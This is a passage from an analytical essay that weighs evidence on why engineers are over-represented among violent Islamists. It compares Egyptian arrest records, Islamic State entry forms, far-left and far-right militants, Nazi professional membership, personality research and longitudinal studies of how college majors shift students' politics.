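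The strongest predictor was attending al-Azhar, where every student must pass a religious component whatever the subject. This may be partly because protest was concentrated there. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported 1,677 student protests at public universities in the first semester after the coup, with the most at al-Azhar. But heavy policing of its campuses can't be the whole explanation, because the security forces also killed al-Azhar students at about five times the rate of other students, and most of those deaths occurred away from campuses and outside term.

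Within al-Azhar, students of religious subjects had no higher arrest rate than other students, which suggests that course content mattered less than who went to the university. Brotherhood members told Ketchley and Biggs in interviews that their parents, also members, had sent them to al-Azhar's schools as children to ensure a religious upbringing. This selection happened long before anyone chose a degree. Religious schooling also predicted arrest much better than any technical subject did, which supports the reviewers of *Engineers of Jihad* who wanted more discussion of religion.

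### The academic-elite explanation

Ketchley and Biggs conclude that Islamist activism in Egypt attracts the academic elite, as student protest does elsewhere. In the United States, researchers have repeatedly found more protest at selective universities and among students with good grades. Unlike the Egyptian activists, those protesters tended to study the social sciences or humanities. But prestige in Egypt depends mostly on the subject rather than the university. Subject accounts for 75 percent of the variation in entry grades, and institution for only 7 percent. An ambitious Egyptian is therefore more likely to study medicine or engineering, whereas an ambitious American might study history at a famous university.

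Some historical evidence supports this explanation. Engineering students, including nationalists, socialists and liberals, were at the front of Egypt's anti-government protests in the late 1960s. One of them said at the time that the education ministry sent the best pupils to engineering, "causing them to be prominent in politics as they were prominent in science". In Turkey, engineers were prominent on the left in the 1970s, before the Islamist movement overtook it. If able students lead whichever opposition is strongest at the time, their prominence among Islamists need not reflect a particular attraction to Islamism.

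The science requirement is harder to explain this way, because it was still associated with 1.78 times as many arrests after the model controlled for grades. Ketchley and Biggs reply that the science track has more prestige than its grades alone suggest. They also argue that the result doesn't indicate a technocratic mindset, because the science faculties also teach subjects they classify as nontechnical: physics, applied arts, physiotherapy and home economics. This second argument is weak, because few people would call physics nontechnical, and the other three subjects have only about 1 percent of the students in those faculties, compared with 42 percent in engineering. A broad scientific or technical outlook could still be part of the explanation.

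Even so, the Egyptian arrests don't fit the theory in *Engineers of Jihad*. The book distinguishes engineers from scientists, arguing that scientists learn to ask questions while engineering students rely more on answers that others have already given. But the Egyptian police arrested science students at a higher rate than engineering students.

It is also unclear what the grades measure. The model uses the lowest grade that a faculty accepts, not the arrested student's own. Ketchley and Biggs suggest confidence as the explanation, because longitudinal studies have found that people who feel able to influence politics are more likely to protest later. They also accept that students from better-off families almost certainly earn higher grades and take science more often, but they have no data on family background. The Brotherhood may also have preferred such students. The political sociologist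 Hazim Kandil argues that it recruited doctors and engineers because it valued obedience above analytical thinking. Students with top grades also have more reason to expect good careers, so the grades could partly measure the expectations on which the blocked-careers explanation depends.

The arrested students' years of study fit that explanation poorly. Among the 1,102 whose year Ketchley and Biggs knew, 62 percent were in their first two years. If fear of unemployment drives students to protest, those about to graduate should be the most active. They call this modest evidence, which seems right. In a four-year course with equal numbers in each year, half the students are in the first two years anyway, and a first-year student may already know that engineers in his town cannot find work. Still, the figure should be below 50 percent if fear of unemployment were the main cause.

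The early arrests are just as hard to explain by technical training. A degree course can't have done much to shape a student by his second year, and becoming a full member of the Brotherhood can take several years. Many of these students must have started joining the movement before university.

### Protest and violence

The anti-coup protests were overwhelmingly non-violent. In the two-pyramid model, most of these students were activists, even though the new government treated their movement as a terrorist organization. The study therefore can't refute a claim about who joins violent groups.

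The Egyptian data agree well with Gambetta and Hertog's finding that engineers dominate the elite graduates in violent groups but not in peaceful ones. Engineers were 49.5 percent of the arrested students in engineering, medicine, pharmacology and science, compared with 55.8 percent of all male students in those four faculties. They were therefore slightly under-represented among elite students arrested for peaceful Islamist politics. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison because it does not rely on politicians and party founders, and the number of students in each faculty is known.

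Nor can grades explain the violent groups, where doctors are much less common than engineers even though medicine in Egypt demands slightly higher grades.

The Egyptian study does weaken a broader version of the thesis, that engineers' habits of mind draw them to Islamist politics of any kind. Islamists have led Egypt's associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists as well as its engineering association. Writers on the subject often cite the engineering association, or the engineers among the Brotherhood's leaders, but these examples are better evidence about elite graduates than about engineers.

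The pattern in violent groups may also have changed over time. Saad Eddin Ibrahim, who interviewed Egyptian militants in the 1970s, later studied militants arrested in the 1990s. The share who were college students or graduates had fallen from 80 to 20 percent, and the share of those studying elite subjects such as medicine and engineering from 51 to 11 percent. Ketchley and Biggs caution that these percentages are based on very few people. A larger and more recent sample of a violent group would be a better check.

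### The Islamic State's entry forms

The Islamic State's forms look at first like that sample. A defector took them with him, and journalists obtained copies in early 2016. NBC News gave its copies to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. There, Dodwell, Milton and Rassler analyzed the records of 4,173 recruits, most of whom had arrived in 2013 or 2014, for *The Caliphate's Global Workforce* (2016). They matched about 98 percent of the documents to a collection the US Defense Department already held.

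Each form had 23 fields, including blood type, previous jihad experience and whether the recruit wanted to be a suicide bomber. There was a field for level of education, but none for the subject. The education field was blank for 750 people, or 18 percent. Dodwell and colleagues sorted the remaining answers by level and found 1,028 recruits who had gone beyond high school without reaching graduate study. They did not publish a count of subjects, but noted that 119 recruits said they studied religion or Islamic law. Their list of advanced degrees includes master's degrees in mechanical and chemical engineering, but a few examples can't show whether engineers were unusually common. Their categories for previous occupations don't help either, because there is no separate category for engineers.

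The forms contain better evidence on whether the group wanted people with technical skills, because officials sometimes added notes about useful recruits. One official wrote that a 28-year-old was important because he had experience in chemistry. The man had a master's degree in chemical engineering and had lived in Germany for seven years. According to an internal document from 2008, commanders of the group's predecessor in Iraq had wasted their fighters' talents. One of those fighters, a foreign volunteer with a background in computing, left after months of idleness. This evidence shows that the Islamic State tried to use people's skills once they had arrived. The recruitment explanation requires that it sought people out for their academic backgrounds, and Dodwell and colleagues could not tell whether it had.

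### The Saudi recruits

The only published count of fields of study from the forms is in *Saudi Foreign Fighters* (Al-Saud, 2019), from a research center at King's College London. The paper examined the records of 759 Saudi citizens and residents, 209 of whom had given a field of study. Of those 209, 25 (12 percent) had studied engineering, 81 religion, and 14 computing. Counting the computing students as engineers would raise the engineering share to 19 percent.

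Al-Saud compares this with the larger sample in *Engineers of Jihad*, where he says the "overwhelming majority" had studied engineering. That exaggerates the share, which was 45 percent, but the contrast is still large. It also fits the earlier Saudi exception, which was based on two engineers among 20 people. Missing answers probably don't explain the contrast. By Al-Saud's figures, 336 of the recruits had studied beyond high school, and 127 of them gave no subject. All 127 would have to be engineers for the Saudi share to reach 45 percent.

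The larger sample makes the exception much more certain but does less to explain it. Gambetta and Hertog attributed the lack of engineers among Saudi militants to Saudi engineers' good job prospects. Al-Saud found that 15 percent of the Saudi recruits were unemployed, but he does not report how many of those were engineers or graduates in religion. He thinks war and sectarian conflict in the region explain more than the recruits' economic circumstances, because the recruits were better educated than the Saudi labor force and many had traveled abroad. Twelve percent is low compared with other militants, but he gives no figure for the share of engineers among Saudi students, so it could be above or below what one would expect from Saudi universities.

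The forms do not establish whether engineers were overrepresented in the Islamic State as a whole. Recruits' fields of study have been counted for only one country, and earlier research had already found few engineers there. A similar count for Tunisians, Egyptians or Moroccans could show whether the overrepresentation found in older groups persisted.

### Unemployment and status

*Unemployment and Violent Extremism* (Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) used the same forms to study economic motives. It compared people with primary, secondary and university education within each country, and found that levels with higher unemployment tended to supply more recruits. The link was strongest in countries near Syria and disappeared beyond about 2,500 kilometers. It is consistent with frustration over blocked careers in general, but also with the simpler explanation that people without jobs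 have less to lose by leaving.

Cerina, Barrie and colleagues, in *Explaining Recruitment to Extremism*, compared 1,051 recruits from nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa with men who answered a public opinion survey there. They classed a man as low-status if he was unemployed or did manual or agricultural work. Overall, higher-status men were more likely to join, and a university education probably raised the odds a little further. If blocked careers were the main cause, low-status graduates should have been especially likely to join. They were in Egypt, where the data covered only 66 recruits. In Tunisia, with 426 recruits, higher-status graduates were more likely to join than low-status ones.

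The Tunisian result is evidence against the idea that frustrated graduates in general are drawn to violent groups. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about engineers, because both studies recorded people's level of education but not their field. A Tunisian engineer working as a laborer would therefore be recorded the same way as a history graduate doing the same job.

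## Academic backgrounds on the far left and far right, and the personality explanation

If temperament helped draw engineers to violent Islamist groups, it should also have drawn them to some movements unrelated to Islam. Gambetta and Hertog looked for this pattern in the education of militants on the far left and far right. They had no single large sample, so they built the comparison from short lists of names, older studies and information from other researchers.

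### Law and humanities students on the far left

Violent left-wing groups after the Second World War had many educated members but hardly any engineers. Gambetta and Hertog traced the higher education of 17 members of the Red Army Faction, which carried out bombings, kidnappings and killings in West Germany, and found no engineers. A database of 67 members of the Red Brigades and other radical left-wing groups in Italy included 16 who had been to university. Ten had studied arts, humanities or social sciences, five had studied natural sciences, mathematics or physics, and one had studied engineering.

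Only general descriptions exist for other countries. The Japanese Red Army drew mostly on liberal arts students, with a few from medicine and one physicist. Latin American guerrillas of the late 1960s were mostly graduates of law, humanities and medicine.

| Movement | People with known higher education | Engineers | Most common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Army Faction | 17 | 0 | Humanities (German left-wing terrorists generally) |
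| Red Brigades and other Italian groups | 16 | 1 | Arts, humanities and social sciences (10) |
| Anarchists, 19th and 20th centuries | 54 | 6 | Law (20), philosophy (15), medicine (10) |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 93 | 10 | Medicine (16), economics and business (14) |
| German and Austrian far right | 29 | 6 | Not given |
| Leaders of US far-right groups | 7 | 3 or 4 | Not given |

The German and Italian groups together had one engineer among 33 people. If engineers made up 16.2 percent of the relevant graduates, the share used earlier for Western countries, one would expect about five, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 2 percent. But that share may be too high for these groups. In their interview with Good Authority, Gambetta and Hertog mention that women are over-represented among radical leftists, and few women studied engineering in the 1960s and 1970s.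 If the share were 10 percent, the chance would rise to about 14 percent. The case for a real shortage of engineers therefore rests more on the similar reports from Japan, the United States and Latin America than on these two lists.

Turkey and Iran are clear exceptions. An older survey of 350 urban left-wing revolutionaries, from 18 groups in ten countries, found many engineers only in the Turkish and Iranian groups, which came from the only Muslim countries in the survey. A temperament that kept engineers out of the left in Germany evidently did not do so in Turkey. The academic-elite explanation that Ketchley and Biggs proposed for Egypt fits these two cases better.

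Gambetta and Hertog take the exceptions as evidence for the blocked-careers explanation, since blocked careers could push engineers in Muslim countries toward any radical group. They add that engineers who could choose between a secular left-wing group and an Islamic one more often chose the Islamic one. In Iran, for example, humanities and social science students dominated the Marxist guerrillas in the 1970s, while students of the physical sciences dominated the Mojahedin, who combined Marxism with Islam. This supports their case a little, although their theory treats physical science and engineering as different.

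The friendship explanation also fits the Western left quite well. Student protest in the United States was strongest in the social sciences and humanities, and a violent group that recruits from a protest movement will take on its mix of academic backgrounds, so a special "humanities mindset" isn't needed to explain the pattern.

### Small numbers on the far right

Few far-right militants went to university, which is the main difficulty in estimating how common engineers are among them. In a sample of 287 right-wing extremists and neo-Nazis from 33 German and Austrian groups, Gambetta and Hertog found 29 known to have had higher education. Six of the 29, or 21 percent, were engineers. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 40 percent. Engineers make up 16.2 percent of graduates, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.3, and even this excess might disappear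 if the comparison included only male graduates. Gambetta and Hertog accept that engineers are present on the far right but not clearly over-represented. They also found no excess of engineers in three legal far-right parties in Germany.

The American figure is even weaker. Gambetta and Hertog write that four of seven far-right leaders were engineers, but one of the four had worked in the electronics industry and may not have had an engineering degree. Leaders may also differ from ordinary members.

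The evidence that engineers are more common on the far right than on the far left is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they are overrepresented on the far right. If ideology made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between six engineers in 29 and one in 33 would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Gambetta and Hertog gathered more profiles for their book and told Good Authority that engineers had a significant presence on the far right in Germany, Russia and the United States but were nearly absent on the far left. Sex might explain part of this difference too, because the far right attracts mostly men.

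A 1948 survey of 3,890 students at Cairo University found that engineering students had the most sympathy for fascist ideology. Engineers still had good prospects then, so blocked careers are unlikely to explain this. But the survey recorded sympathy, which is a much weaker commitment than membership.

### Doctors, lawyers, teachers and engineers under Nazism

The data from Nazi Germany cover many more people, but they concern membership in a mass party, not violence. In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (2026), Bosshart, Deter and colleagues used nearly all the surviving membership cards and found that about 11 million people, or one in six German adults, had joined the Nazi Party by 1945.

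By 1945, between 50 and 65 percent of non-Jewish German doctors had joined the Nazi Party, a much higher share than in any other academic profession, according to *Health professionals played 'central role' in Nazi crimes* (2023), a news report on a study in *The Lancet*. Other estimates are a little lower. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany* gives about 49 percent for the whole medical profession but notes that recent research suggests a higher figure. DrBicuspid's *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany* puts doctors at about 45 percent and teachers at about 25 percent. The estimates probably differ partly because some totals include Jewish doctors, who could not join.

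If half of doctors joined the party, compared with one in six adults, their odds ratio was 5. But most doctors and most party members were men. If a quarter of German men joined, the doctors' odds ratio compared with men alone would be 3, close to the figure for engineers among violent Islamists in the 2009 study.

No comparable figures show engineers joining at such a rate. But the historian Jarausch (2002) finds in *The Conundrum of Complicity* that technicians, veterinarians and foresters were more likely to join before 1933 than members of the more established professions. He thinks legal bans on joining may have deterred some people in those professions.

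His numbers for the Nazi professional leagues show no rush of engineers either. By early 1933, about 1,500 people had joined the lawyers' league, 11,000 the teachers' league and several thousand the league for engineers and architects. *The Perils of Professionalism* (Jarausch, 2012; first published in 1986) gives figures on the purge of Jewish professionals that can be used to estimate the size of each profession. The purge applied to 1,443 engineers, or 0.71 percent of the total, which implies about 203,000 engineers. The same calculation gives about 288,000 teachers and 18,600 lawyers. The leagues had therefore attracted up to 8 percent of lawyers, about 4 percent of teachers and perhaps 2 percent of engineers. These figures are rough. The lawyers' league was also open to other jurists, and the engineers' league was the youngest of the three.

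Lawyers and doctors were also prominent in the SS, the party's paramilitary elite. Bosshart and colleagues found that its members were disproportionately young men with above-average education, often degrees or doctorates, who worked in academic, legal or medical professions. Jarausch describes how an elite group of young lawyers in the SS and the Gestapo planned genocide. Engineers took part too, by building the concentration camps. Researchers who had started with the SS instead of al-Qaeda would probably have looked for a problem in law and medicine.

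### How far careers explain joining

The Depression gave all four professions reasons to be angry. According to Jarausch, trainee teachers waited up to ten years for a post, and the number of unemployed engineers, already in the tens of thousands, doubled each year. Nazi groups proposed to make room by excluding Jews, women and foreigners. Lawyers and doctors had the most to gain. Jarausch estimates that about a third of lawyers and a third of doctors came from Jewish backgrounds. By the narrower religious definition in the German census, the purge of Jews applied to 16 percent of lawyers but fewer than 1 percent of engineers.

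The timing of membership also suggests that people joined to help their careers. Bosshart and colleagues found that the large surge of 1933 began only after the March election, when it was clear the Nazis would keep power. The National Interest's *The Truth About Hitler's Army* summarizes research by the political scientist Jürgen Falter, who concluded that opportunism and ambition played a growing role in recruitment after January 1933. He found no evidence that people had to join, and 760,000 members resigned between 1925 and 1945.

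Membership in the professional leagues after 1933 is poor evidence of what a profession believed. Lawyers and teachers practically had to join to keep working, whereas Jarausch finds that engineers had more freedom because they depended on private employers, who might care more about competence than ideology.

Career pressure doesn't easily explain why doctors joined the party more often than teachers. The state employed most teachers and could dismiss them, yet about 25 percent of teachers joined, compared with 45 percent or more of doctors. Women made up a larger share of teachers than of doctors, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it. Nazi doctrine also appealed especially to doctors. *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937* (1998) argues that economic distress made the profession receptive, and that doctors liked an ideology that offered biological solutions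 to social problems. Many already believed in "racial hygiene", a program for controlling who could have children.

This suggests that a discipline may also be over-represented because the movement's doctrine gives people in that discipline an important role. This explanation doesn't require them to have a distinctive personality, and if it is right, we would expect different professions to be over-represented in different movements.

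Early members' own writing suggests that their motives were mixed. In 1934, party members entered a prize competition for accounts of why they had joined. Bosshart and colleagues used a language model to classify 580 of these accounts. National renewal or order appeared as a cause in 63 percent, social belonging in 53 percent, anti-communism in 49 percent, economic hardship in 29 percent and antisemitism in 26 percent. The writers were mostly early and committed members, who had good reason to present themselves as idealists, so hardship and ambition may have mattered more than they admitted.

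Membership also seems to have spread locally. After one person joined, others who shared that person's municipality, type of workplace or surname tended to follow, most often within five years. Since the data cover only people who eventually joined, they can't show whether the first member persuaded the rest or all of them responded to the same events. But one would expect this pattern if a profession's share of the membership depended partly on who joined first.

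The party's early members differed considerably from their neighbors in occupation and sex, but as the party grew, later members increasingly resembled their neighbors. If personality matters, it probably matters most in small and risky movements, before joining becomes ordinary.

### Disgust, loyalty to one's own group and the need for closure

*Engineers of Jihad* bases its personality explanation on three traits that psychologists have linked to conservative and right-wing attitudes. The first is how easily a person feels disgust. Researchers ask people how unpleasant they would find, say, spoiled food or a dirty toilet, and some also record bodily reactions to unpleasant pictures. The second is a strong preference for one's own group, which researchers can measure by comparing how people rate insiders and outsiders or how they divide money between them. The third is the need for cognitive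 closure, a preference for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity, which researchers measure by asking how far people agree with statements about disliking uncertain situations or wanting clear rules.

Gambetta and Hertog argue that radical Islamism and the far right appeal to all three traits, because both promise to purify society, defend the group against outsiders and establish a clear order. In their interview with Good Authority, they report that in multinational survey data the traits are stronger on average among engineering graduates, and weaker among humanities and social science graduates and among women. The groups with weaker traits are over-represented on the far left, so one set of traits accounts for who joins each side.

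In the interview, they give the direction of these differences but not their size. They infer how important the traits are from how regularly the pattern appears across countries, but a difference can appear in every country and still be tiny.

The findings also depend on how the survey measured the traits. On the standard questionnaires, women usually report more disgust than men, the opposite of what Gambetta and Hertog found, so they may have measured something closer to moral disapproval. General social surveys seldom include full personality questionnaires, so researchers often have to use questions about related attitudes instead. If they use a question about immigrants to measure loyalty to one's own group, for example, they are partly measuring the political opinion that the trait is supposed to explain.

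The German doctors create another problem for the personality explanation. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* proposes that physicians were vulnerable because their profession valued conformity, obedience to authority and the prevention of contamination, which sounds much like the profile Gambetta and Hertog give engineers. Yet doctors were much rarer than engineers among violent Islamists. If medicine attracts such people in one country but not in another, these traits no longer predict which profession will be prominent. Because the explanation can be fitted to either profession afterward, it needs a direct test, ideally one that measures the traits in students before any of them join an extremist movement.

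### What surveys of extremists add

One such test would be whether people with extreme views on the left and right differ as the theory requires. Helbling and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 people and found more similarities than a strict left-right division would suggest. According to *Radicalism, Extremism, Fundamentalism* (2026), the University of Mannheim's press release on the study, people with radical, extremist or fundamentalist attitudes were often younger men with relatively little education who felt that others did not take them seriously enough. That feeling could come from discrimination, low income, disappointment with politics or a marginal place in one's social group.

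The study supports Gambetta and Hertog on one point, since it found that women were more likely to be left-wing than right-wing radicals. Its emphasis on a lack of recognition is closer to the blocked-careers explanation than to the one based on a taste for order. But most respondents with extreme attitudes were not frustrated graduates, and they had little education, unlike the militants in the Muslim world.

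A desire for certainty also doesn't easily explain support for violence. Around 60 percent of both left-wing and right-wing extremists supported some form of political violence, compared with 10 to 20 percent of religious fundamentalists and 4 to 9 percent of the whole population. Helbling and colleagues define fundamentalists as people who believe that religious rules have only one interpretation, which contains infallible truth. If a desire for certainty led directly to support for violence, we would expect fundamentalists to support it at least as often as extremists do. Hostility to democracy can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, because it is part of both definitions.

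Cognitive rigidity is difficulty in giving up a rule or belief when it stops working. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires and with tasks such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Some find more of it among conservatives, while others find more of it among strong partisans on both sides. Gambetta and Hertog's explanation depends on the first result, because if people at both extremes are equally rigid, rigidity might help explain why engineers become extremists but not why they avoid the far left.

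### Whether average differences are large enough

Even a well-measured personality difference between fields would be a difference in averages, while violent extremists are a tiny minority. Whether a small average difference could produce a large excess of engineers among them depends on how the likelihood of joining varies with the trait.

Suppose scores on a trait follow a bell curve with the same spread in every field, and engineers average 0.3 standard deviations higher than other graduates. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. The two groups' scores would largely overlap, and a randomly chosen engineer would score higher than a randomly chosen graduate from another field about 58 percent of the time.

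Suppose that everyone above some very high score becomes an extremist and nobody else does. If 1 in 10,000 other graduates is above that score, about 3.1 in 10,000 engineers will be. A small difference in average scores would then nearly reproduce the odds ratio of 3.5 in the 2009 study. This is the best case for the personality explanation, and it shows why one cannot dismiss that explanation just because most engineers are ordinary.

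But it assumes that the trait alone decides who becomes an extremist. On that assumption, a person one standard deviation higher than another would be over 30 times as likely to become one. It is more realistic to assume that the risk rises gradually with the trait, and that friends, opportunities and political events also matter. If each standard deviation doubled the risk, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations would make engineers only 1.23 times as likely to join as other graduates. A ratio of 3.5 would require a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, which would be obvious in any engineering faculty. Three unrelated traits, each with a gap of 0.3 and each doubling the risk per standard deviation, would together give a ratio of about 1.9. Closure, disgust and loyalty to one's own group probably overlap, so their joint effect would be smaller.

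On these assumptions, personality could easily explain the small excess on the German and Austrian far right, if that excess is real. Much of the excess among violent Islamists would have to come from other causes, such as blocked careers or recruitment through friends.

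## What happens to students' politics during a degree

According to the personality explanation, engineers already have a distinctive outlook when they arrive at university. Hayek thought technical training helps to create one. The surveys discussed so far can't distinguish between these explanations because each respondent answered only once. To measure a training effect, researchers need to question the same students before and after their degrees.

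*Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) draws on surveys of about 300,000 students who started at 477 American colleges between 1990 and 2015. The students filled in one questionnaire on arrival and another around graduation. On both, they placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right and gave their opinions on issues such as taxes, abortion and health care.

### Separating the choice of a field from its effect

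Students in every group of fields moved left during college. The share who called themselves liberal or far left rose by almost 11 percentage points in the social sciences, 10.5 in the humanities and arts, 8.1 in the natural sciences, 6 in engineering (which here includes mathematics and computer science), 5.3 in health and education, and 2.4 in business and economics.

These figures mix selection with training, because students who pick sociology might have moved left whatever they studied. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer therefore compared students who had looked alike on arrival. For example, two first-year students might give the same answers about politics and both plan to study physics, but one graduates in physics and the other switches to engineering. If the switchers regularly end up further right, the degree becomes a more likely reason than anything they brought with them. Their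 regression made many such comparisons at once, controlling for students' initial ideology, positions on specific issues, intended subject, and life goals such as becoming rich or helping others.

Compared with studying natural science, studying the humanities or social sciences moved students about 0.09 standard deviations to the left, while economics or business moved them about 0.14 to the right. Engineering, health and education moved them about 0.06 to the right. For comparison, new students from Texas were 0.32 standard deviations to the right of new students from New York. The difference in effect between business and the humanities was about two-thirds as large, and the difference between engineering and natural science was about a fifth as large.

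The paper's introduction and results section give opposite findings for engineering. According to the introduction, students of engineering, health or education become 2 to 3 percentage points more likely than natural science students to call themselves liberal or far left. According to the results section, they become less likely to do so by the same amount. The detailed estimates support the results section, placing engineering 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations to the right of natural science among men and women, at public and private colleges, and in earlier and later years. Engineering students still moved left overall, but by less than natural science students did. Within the engineering group, computer science was furthest left and mechanical engineering furthest right.

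Selection had a larger effect than training in the clearest comparison, between students of business and economics and students of the humanities and social sciences. The business and economics students were already 0.35 standard deviations further to the right when they arrived, and the estimated effect of their studies was about 0.22 standard deviations.

The balance also differs by issue. The table gives the percentage of students who agreed with each statement at entry and at graduation.

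| Statement | Engineering and math | Natural sciences | Social sciences | Business and economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy people should pay a larger share of taxes | 61.2 → 58.3 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 61.9 → 66.7 | 51.9 → 47.8 |
| The country needs a national health care plan | 62.3 → 60.1 | 66.0 → 69.2 | 72.5 → 75.0 | 63.3 → 57.1 |
| Abortion should be legal | 52.7 → 60.9 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 56.2 → 67.9 | 51.8 → 61.0 |
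| Racial discrimination is no longer a major problem | 20.7 → 18.6 | 17.1 → 13.5 | 14.7 → 10.1 | 20.5 → 18.6 |
| An individual can do little to change society | 26.4 → 30.9 | 21.4 → 24.8 | 20.7 → 21.0 | 26.8 → 28.5 |

Future engineers and future social scientists had almost the same views on taxing the wealthy when they arrived, but differed by more than 8 points when they graduated. They already differed by 6 points on racial discrimination at entry, and that gap grew only to 8.5. So selection explains most of the final difference on race and very little of the difference on taxes.

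These are raw changes, but the regression shows the same pattern. Studying engineering made students less supportive of higher taxes on the wealthy and a national health plan than studying natural science did. Changes in economic opinions account for about 38 percent of engineering's overall effect on ideology, and changes in cultural opinions for about 13 percent. American engineering courses seem to have made students slightly less keen on government redistribution, which is nearly the opposite of what Hayek feared.

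### Hidden differences between students

Students might still differ in ways that the questionnaires missed. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer tested for this by checking whether the degree a student eventually finished predicted their ideology on arrival. A degree can't affect opinions someone held before starting it, so any link that remained after adding controls would come from selection. Without controls, future social science graduates were 0.14 standard deviations to the left of future natural science graduates. With all the controls except initial ideology, which was now the outcome, the difference fell to 0.03.

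They also calculated how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. If it were as closely related to students' choice of field and final views as their intended subject was, it would reduce the difference between business and the humanities or social sciences only from 0.22 to 0.20.

This is reassuring about business but less so about engineering, where the estimated effect is only about 0.06, so a bias of 0.02 would account for a third of it. Engineering probably does leave students slightly further right than natural science would have, but the true effect could easily be half the estimate.

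The second test used colleges that had greatly expanded their business and economics programs within a year, sometimes because a donor had paid for the new places. If students' own politics did not cause the expansion, later students at the same college should resemble earlier ones except in what they study. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found 104 colleges that had graduation surveys and where the share of students in business and economics had jumped by at least 30 percent.

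After the expansions, the share of students graduating in business or economics rose by about 4 percentage points, and graduates as a whole were 0.05 standard deviations further right. The ideology of incoming students had not changed, which makes it less likely that the shift came from colleges attracting more conservatives.

The effect is surprisingly large, though, because if 4 percent of students switch to business and each moves 0.22 standard deviations to the right, the average for the whole college should move by only about 0.01. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer point out that the other students may also have taken more business courses. That could explain part of the difference, and so could chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09. Colleges that accept a large donation for a business school may also change in other ways. The expansions are good evidence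 that something about a college's courses affects students' politics, but not a reliable measure of how much.

No such test exists for engineering. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer chose business and economics partly because new engineering places could draw students from both left-leaning and right-leaning fields, which would make the result hard to interpret. The causal evidence on engineering therefore comes entirely from comparing similar students.

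### Teachers, classmates and expected pay

Students' politics could change during a degree for reasons other than what they are taught. They might adopt their classmates' opinions, or start to oppose high taxes because they expect to pay them. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer tested both possibilities and concluded that teaching was the main cause.

To test the influence of classmates, researchers compared students who planned the same major at the same college but arrived in different years, since some years happen to bring in more conservatives than others. If students copied one another's politics, those who arrived in a more conservative year should have graduated further right, but they did not. Even the largest effect consistent with the data would explain only about 6 percent of the difference between business and the humanities or social sciences.

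The test of whether expected pay affects students' politics compared students of the same subject at two groups of colleges, those whose graduates earned more than the median for that subject and those whose graduates earned less. Both groups of students changed their politics by about the same amount. Computer science and engineering students also didn't become noticeably more supportive of taxing the rich when the technology industry collapsed around 2000, and neither did business students after the 2008 financial crisis.

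Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer used surveys of professors to study teaching. In the humanities and social sciences, students whose department was one standard deviation further left graduated 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations further left than similar students elsewhere. They treat professors' politics as a rough measure of the whole intellectual environment, including course content.

But the professors' politics had no clear effect in engineering, or in business and economics, where the overall shift to the right was largest. For these fields, the argument that teaching changes students' politics depends on having ruled out the other two explanations. That is much weaker than direct evidence, because there may be untested causes, such as internships or the kinds of employers who visit campus.

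*Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) provides more direct evidence on professors, using data on 43,321 students at one selective state university. It compares students who took the same course, such as introductory microeconomics, in terms when different people taught it. Students seldom choose when to take a required course based on the teacher's politics, so this comes close to assigning teachers at random. The study uses voter records to identify which party the students belonged to after college.

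Democratic instructors did not make students more likely to become Democrats. Taking about three more courses with Democrats lowered the probability by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.5 points. In the humanities and social sciences, Democratic instructors made students slightly more likely to become Republicans, but this result disappeared in most groups of students when the researchers included advanced courses.

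Baum and colleagues also found that students sort themselves by politics throughout their degrees. Students who became more liberal took more courses from Democratic professors after their views changed, but not while they were changing. Someone who compared students only at graduation might therefore conclude that the professors had made them more liberal.

The two studies' results would both make sense if the subject matter influences students and the teacher's personal politics do not. Comparing two people who teach the same course removes most of the effect of the course's content, but comparing whole departments leaves it in, because a left-leaning sociology department may offer different courses from a conservative one. Baum and colleagues cite separate evidence of the subject matter's influence from a 2025 study by Ainsworth and others, which found that science-focused and humanities-focused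 school curricula changed pupils' political views.

In an analysis of 435,000 course descriptions, when the share of liberal students in a department rose by 10 percentage points, the share of its courses that mentioned left-leaning topics rose by nearly five. A higher share of Democratic teachers had no such effect. So a department's courses may be more liberal partly because its students already were.

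The studies also disagree about whether classmates affect students' politics. In Baum and colleagues' data, a student whose classmates included 10 percentage points more liberals was half a percentage point more likely to become a Democrat. That effect is small, but Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found none. This may be because they defined peers as everyone planning the same major, while Baum and colleagues looked at students actually enrolled in the same classes.

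Neither study makes it likely that engineering professors pass on conservative politics. Baum and colleagues found that engineering had the lowest share of Democrats of any field at the state universities they examined, but that share was still 35 percent, and Republicans made up no more than 15 percent of any field. Engineering courses may contain less of whatever moves other students left, but that can't be the whole explanation, because engineering students' support for higher taxes on the wealthy and for national health care fell.

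### Learning whom to blame

Course content might change students' politics by teaching them to blame people's troubles on either circumstances or character. This idea comes from attribution theory, which concerns how people explain what happens to themselves and others. A sociology student spends years studying explanations based on circumstances. An accounting student hears more about incentives and individual choices, and a mechanical engineering student may hardly discuss human behavior at all.

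If the theory is right, field of study should affect opinions that depend on such explanations, but not how much people care about politics. The evidence comes from the surveys described in the first section, which scored fields by their emphasis on cultural and communicative skills. Fields with high scores are called human-centered. American graduates of the most human-centered fields were about 12 percentage points less likely than graduates of the least human-centered fields to endorse taking the law into their own hands, and about 19 points less likely to want the federal government to promote Christian values.

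As predicted, Americans' field of study was not related to their hostility toward the other party or to their moral disengagement, which here means willingness to vilify political opponents or excuse harming them. In the European data, there was weak evidence that graduates of human-centered fields were more hostile toward other parties.

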